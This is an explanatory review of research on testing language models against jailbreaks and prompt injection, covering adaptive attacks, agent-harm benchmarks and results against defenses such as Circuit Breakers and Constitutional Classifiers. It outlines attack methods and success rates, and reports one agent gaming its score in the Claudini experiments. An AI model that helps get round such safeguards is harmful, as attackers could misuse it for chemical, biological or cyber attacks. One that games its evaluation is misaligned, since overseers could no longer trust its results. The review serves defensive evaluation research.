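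A newer leaderboard from the research organization FAR.AI compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives estimates for four leading models, which differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Cost is a natural unit for adaptive testing because it allows comparisons even when each model needs a different attack, but a more skilled attacker might still find a cheaper attack than the testers did.

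### From chatbots to agents

Andriushchenko has since worked on benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. A jailbroken agent can act on a harmful request as well as answer it.

OS-Harm, from researchers at EPFL and Carnegie Mellon University, tests agents that operate a computer. It covers three kinds of harm, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*. In misuse, the user asks for something harmful. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page, to override the user's. In misalignment, the agent pursues goals that nobody gave it. The benchmark adapts everyday tasks from OSWorld, an existing test of computer skills. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *OS-Harm* lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning it can still distinguish between models.

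*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) focuses on misuse. The researchers wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. Each task takes several steps with simulated tools, so agents send no real emails or payments. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. An agent gets full marks only if it completes the task, so a jailbreak that produces useless work scores poorly. The researchers keep 30% of the tasks private so developers cannot train on them.

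They first gave agents the tasks directly, then added a jailbreak template originally designed for chatbots. The attack was static, because they had tuned the template mainly on one practice task and used the same version on every model, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Harm score, direct request | Harm score, with template | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
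| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused even without a jailbreak. One fixed template removed most refusals from the other three models, and the jailbroken agents remained competent. On the tasks it did not refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the template, compared with 82% on harmless versions. Because the imitation tools make the tasks easier than real crimes, the scores measure compliance and basic skill more than the damage an agent could do.

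A further experiment shows that the same static attack could easily have suggested the opposite. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a basic instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's harm score under the template fell from 72.7% to 9.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 29.4%, while Mistral Large 2's barely changed. The researchers had tuned the template without that instruction, and they note that further work might produce a template more effective against the instruction.

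## How far the comparison with images holds

Andriushchenko's case for adaptive testing rests mostly on his own attacks on refusal training. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

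The gap was similar for very different kinds of defense. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and 96% under an adaptive attack. For two defenses that change how the prompt is laid out, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. The filter PIGuard did somewhat better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so the results aren't due to a lenient judge. They conclude that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks gives a false sense of security, and that anyone testing a defense should try as hard as possible to break it.

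Results for MELON, one of the 12 defenses, give a rough idea of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defense works. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. As with R2D2, the strength of the attack accounts for more of its success than tailoring it to the defense does.

These figures aren't a ranking of the defenses, because the team used different benchmarks for different defenses and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. Most of the 12 defenses guard against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, which makes an attack's success easier to establish, since it depends only on whether the model carried out the planted instruction.

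Other researchers also drew the comparison with images. Carlini and colleagues had complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most proposed image defenses were soon found to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. Leo Schwinn and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) that research on language models could repeat the cycle. The October 2025 team is not entirely independent of Andriushchenko, because Florian Tramèr, one of its main contributors, worked with him on JailbreakBench.

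### Circuit Breakers under later tests

The 12 defenses included Circuit Breakers, which Andriushchenko helped develop. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), he and his co-authors reported that the defense cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3 8B from 44.5% to 2.5%. They also reported that it was highly robust against attackers who directly alter the numbers representing a prompt inside the model instead of changing its words.

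About a month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an existing attack of that type and reached 100%. The attack fell within a threat model that the defense's inventors had chosen, but it didn't show that someone limited to ordinary prompts could succeed. Nasr and colleagues showed that in 2025, with a 100% success rate on HarmBench's requests. They checked the results by hand, which matters because earlier research had found that judges wrongly flag more answers from Circuit Breakers models than from ordinary ones.

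So even a team that included a leading advocate of adaptive testing published figures that later attacks overturned. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to try breaking their own defenses by hand, since inventors know those defenses best, but Circuit Breakers suggests that outsiders need to try as well.

### What changes when the input is language

Two of the main contributors to the October study, Carlini and Tramèr, co-wrote a bleaker assessment eight months earlier. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make the old problem harder to define, solve and measure. They add that even the simple version, small changes to images, remains largely unsolved after a decade.

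Image researchers could agree to let an attack change each color value by at most 8 steps, but nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for text. Images need a limit because the correct label depends on the picture. Without one, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be correct. A harmful answer from a language model is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious reason to exclude any prompt.

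People also disagree about which answers are harmful, and those without expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. If a language model judges the answers instead, an output filter that resembles it can score almost perfectly by blocking the answers the judge would count as harmful. The filter can still let through every harmful answer that the judge misses.

Strong attacks on language models are also harder to find automatically. A program attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient because color values can change by tiny amounts. Words can't change that way, and there is no formula for harm that a program could maximize. Skilled people still outperform programs at jailbreaking, although simple programs outperform people at fooling image classifiers. On a selected set of cases in Nasr and colleagues' study, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time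 and human testers succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure is the collective result of a competition with more than 500 participants, so it is weak evidence of what one tester could do.

These differences mostly strengthen Andriushchenko's first claim, that weak tests overstate robustness. If attacks are harder to find, testers miss more of them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that testers have also lost a useful check. An image attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. Attacks on language models have no such limit, yet they often fail without considerable human effort, so testers can't tell from a failure whether the test or the attack was at fault. However,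 a lenient judge can make a language model's defense look worse than it is.

The second claim, that defenses need adaptive testing, becomes more important but harder to act on. Because there is no limit on what an attacker may write, a tester has no natural stopping point. Schwinn and colleagues noted that, in earlier robustness research, outside researchers used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 published defenses. They doubted this would happen again with language models because the tests cost so much more. Nasr and colleagues' study suggests they were too pessimistic, although its authors included staff from three of the leading AI companies.

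The comparison with images is weakest for the third claim, that the field needs shared benchmarks. RobustBench could rank classifiers because every attacker faced the same limit and every success meant the same thing, but neither is true of jailbreaks. Companies also update their models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out, so a published score may describe a system that no longer exists.

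### Simpler goals and noisy scores

Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers test for something simpler than general safety, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one hidden input. Because they know that this input exists, they can conclude that an attack that fails was too weak. This restores a check similar to the one image researchers had.

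However, a model could pass such tests and still be easy to jailbreak. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this, and give past-tense rewording as an example of a weakness that people found by studying the real problem. Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of research but want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding.

Simpler goals could also make scores less noisy. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama-3.1 8B with several reasonable setups. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks.

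Small sets of requests add to the noise. Suppose two attacks each work half the time, and researchers test each on 50 requests drawn separately at random. Chance alone will put their scores at least 20 percentage points apart about 6% of the time. Smaller gaps will be common, so a leaderboard could easily rank attacks or defenses in the wrong order.

That noise hardly matters when a success rate goes from 0% to 100%. Beyer and colleagues themselves cite the tests by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion on 50 requests as an example of a small sample that was convincing. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for Andriushchenko's argument for benchmarks than for his argument for adaptive attacks.

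### The missing AutoAttack

AutoAttack gave image researchers a minimum test that takes little compute. Language models still lack an equivalent. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) offers an automated attack as a "practical step" toward one. The attack needs only the target model's answers, so testers can run it on closed models and on models protected by filters.

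They call this attack "adapting" rather than adaptive because it uses the target's answers to improve itself, but nobody redesigns it for a particular defense. They consider truly adaptive attacks, such as those of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, too laborious to build for every new system. Like AutoAttack, the new attack could serve as a common minimum test, but it would not replace adaptive attacks.

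The attack beat earlier ones on most of the models in the study. Because it learns from a judge's scores, it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the team also had people rate the answers. The team found that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 30% into 94%. The new attack still did much better than earlier ones in the human ratings.

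Testers could rely on AutoAttack for adversarially trained classifiers because better attacks barely changed the result. Nobody has shown that this holds for an automated jailbreak attack, and the gap between 69% for the automated attack and 100% for people in Nasr and colleagues' comparison suggests that people would still find many attacks that a program misses.

### Using AI to adapt attacks

If skilled people are the best attackers but cost too much, AI agents might do some of their work, though early results were modest. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the descriptions and code of 75 image defenses to break. Of these, 24 were easy-to-analyze versions written for a course, and 51 came from real research projects. The agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. Another agent broke 75% of the course versions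 but only 13% of the real defenses.

A year later, Andriushchenko and his co-authors reported much better results in *Claudini* (2026). They gave agents more than 30 existing attacks on language models and had them repeatedly try to build better ones within a fixed computing budget.

| Target | Best existing attack | Best attack built by agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's model for screening messages | 48% | 80% |
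| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

Andriushchenko and his co-authors argue that a defense should at minimum survive attacks of this kind before anyone claims it works. They describe the method as an automated form of adaptive attack. That description fits the OpenAI result, where the agents developed their attacks against the model itself. For Meta-SecAlign, however, the agents developed their attacks on unrelated models and an unrelated task, and the attacks still worked. This is evidence that agents can build better general attacks, which would help more with a new AutoAttack than with testing one particular defense.

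The agents mostly recombined known ideas and did much worse without the collection of earlier attacks. Their attacks also need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them directly on closed models, although the developers can. In one run, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began gaming its score, which did not help on requests held back for the final test. For now, the agents make a minimum test easier to run and stronger, but a defense that passes still needs human testers.

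### Filters that were hard to break

Defenders can also use a second model to check a language model's output for harmful content. They lacked this option with image classifiers, which produce only a label, because a label gives a filter almost no evidence of whether an attack has taken place. Schwinn and colleagues list this among the arguments against their own position.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence for it. These filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model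 would give.

That early version refused far more requests than later ones. A more practical version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The team reported automated tests of this version, but not another 3,000 hours of human attacks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack an older design and three newer ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

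| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks for the older design took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one for the single filter took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version without finding any universal jailbreaks. That version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so its resistance does not come from refusing everything.

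The numbers are too small to show that the newest version is safer than the two-stage filter. If both were equally vulnerable, testers would find about 1.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none almost half the time. The two-stage filter's record is also worse than the table suggests, because experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* what they believe is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

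This record supports Andriushchenko's second claim, since Anthropic learned about these weaknesses through the kind of human testing he recommends. But it also suggests that the history of image defenses is too pessimistic a guide. Attackers broke many of those defenses quickly with simple programs, whereas these filters withstood hundreds of hours of work by skilled attackers.

### What an attack costs

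A defense that takes much longer to break may be an improvement even if someone eventually breaks it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system its testers examined. But the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A benchmark that records only whether a jailbreak exists would give both models the same result.

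Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all. They argue that a defense is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but the effort and expense of an attack still matter for reducing misuse. Most people have limited time and money, and a company may notice someone who sends thousands of suspicious prompts. These obstacles matter less once someone has found a universal jailbreak, because others may need only minutes to copy one that took 27 hours to find.

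*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort by the amount of computation used, and proposes that future work ask whether the result is worth the effort. Its experiments cover three existing types of attack, none of them adapted to the defense. The resulting costs have the same weakness as other results from static attacks:

$$\text{cost of the cheapest attack possible} \;\le\; \text{cost of the cheapest attack found}.$$

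A weak test therefore overstates the cost of breaking a defense, just as it overstates robust accuracy. If testers spend $10,000 on a jailbreak that a more skilled attacker could find for $500, their estimate is 20 times too high. Measuring cost makes it easier to compare defenses that all eventually fail, but testers still need adaptive attacks to find out how little it costs to break each one.
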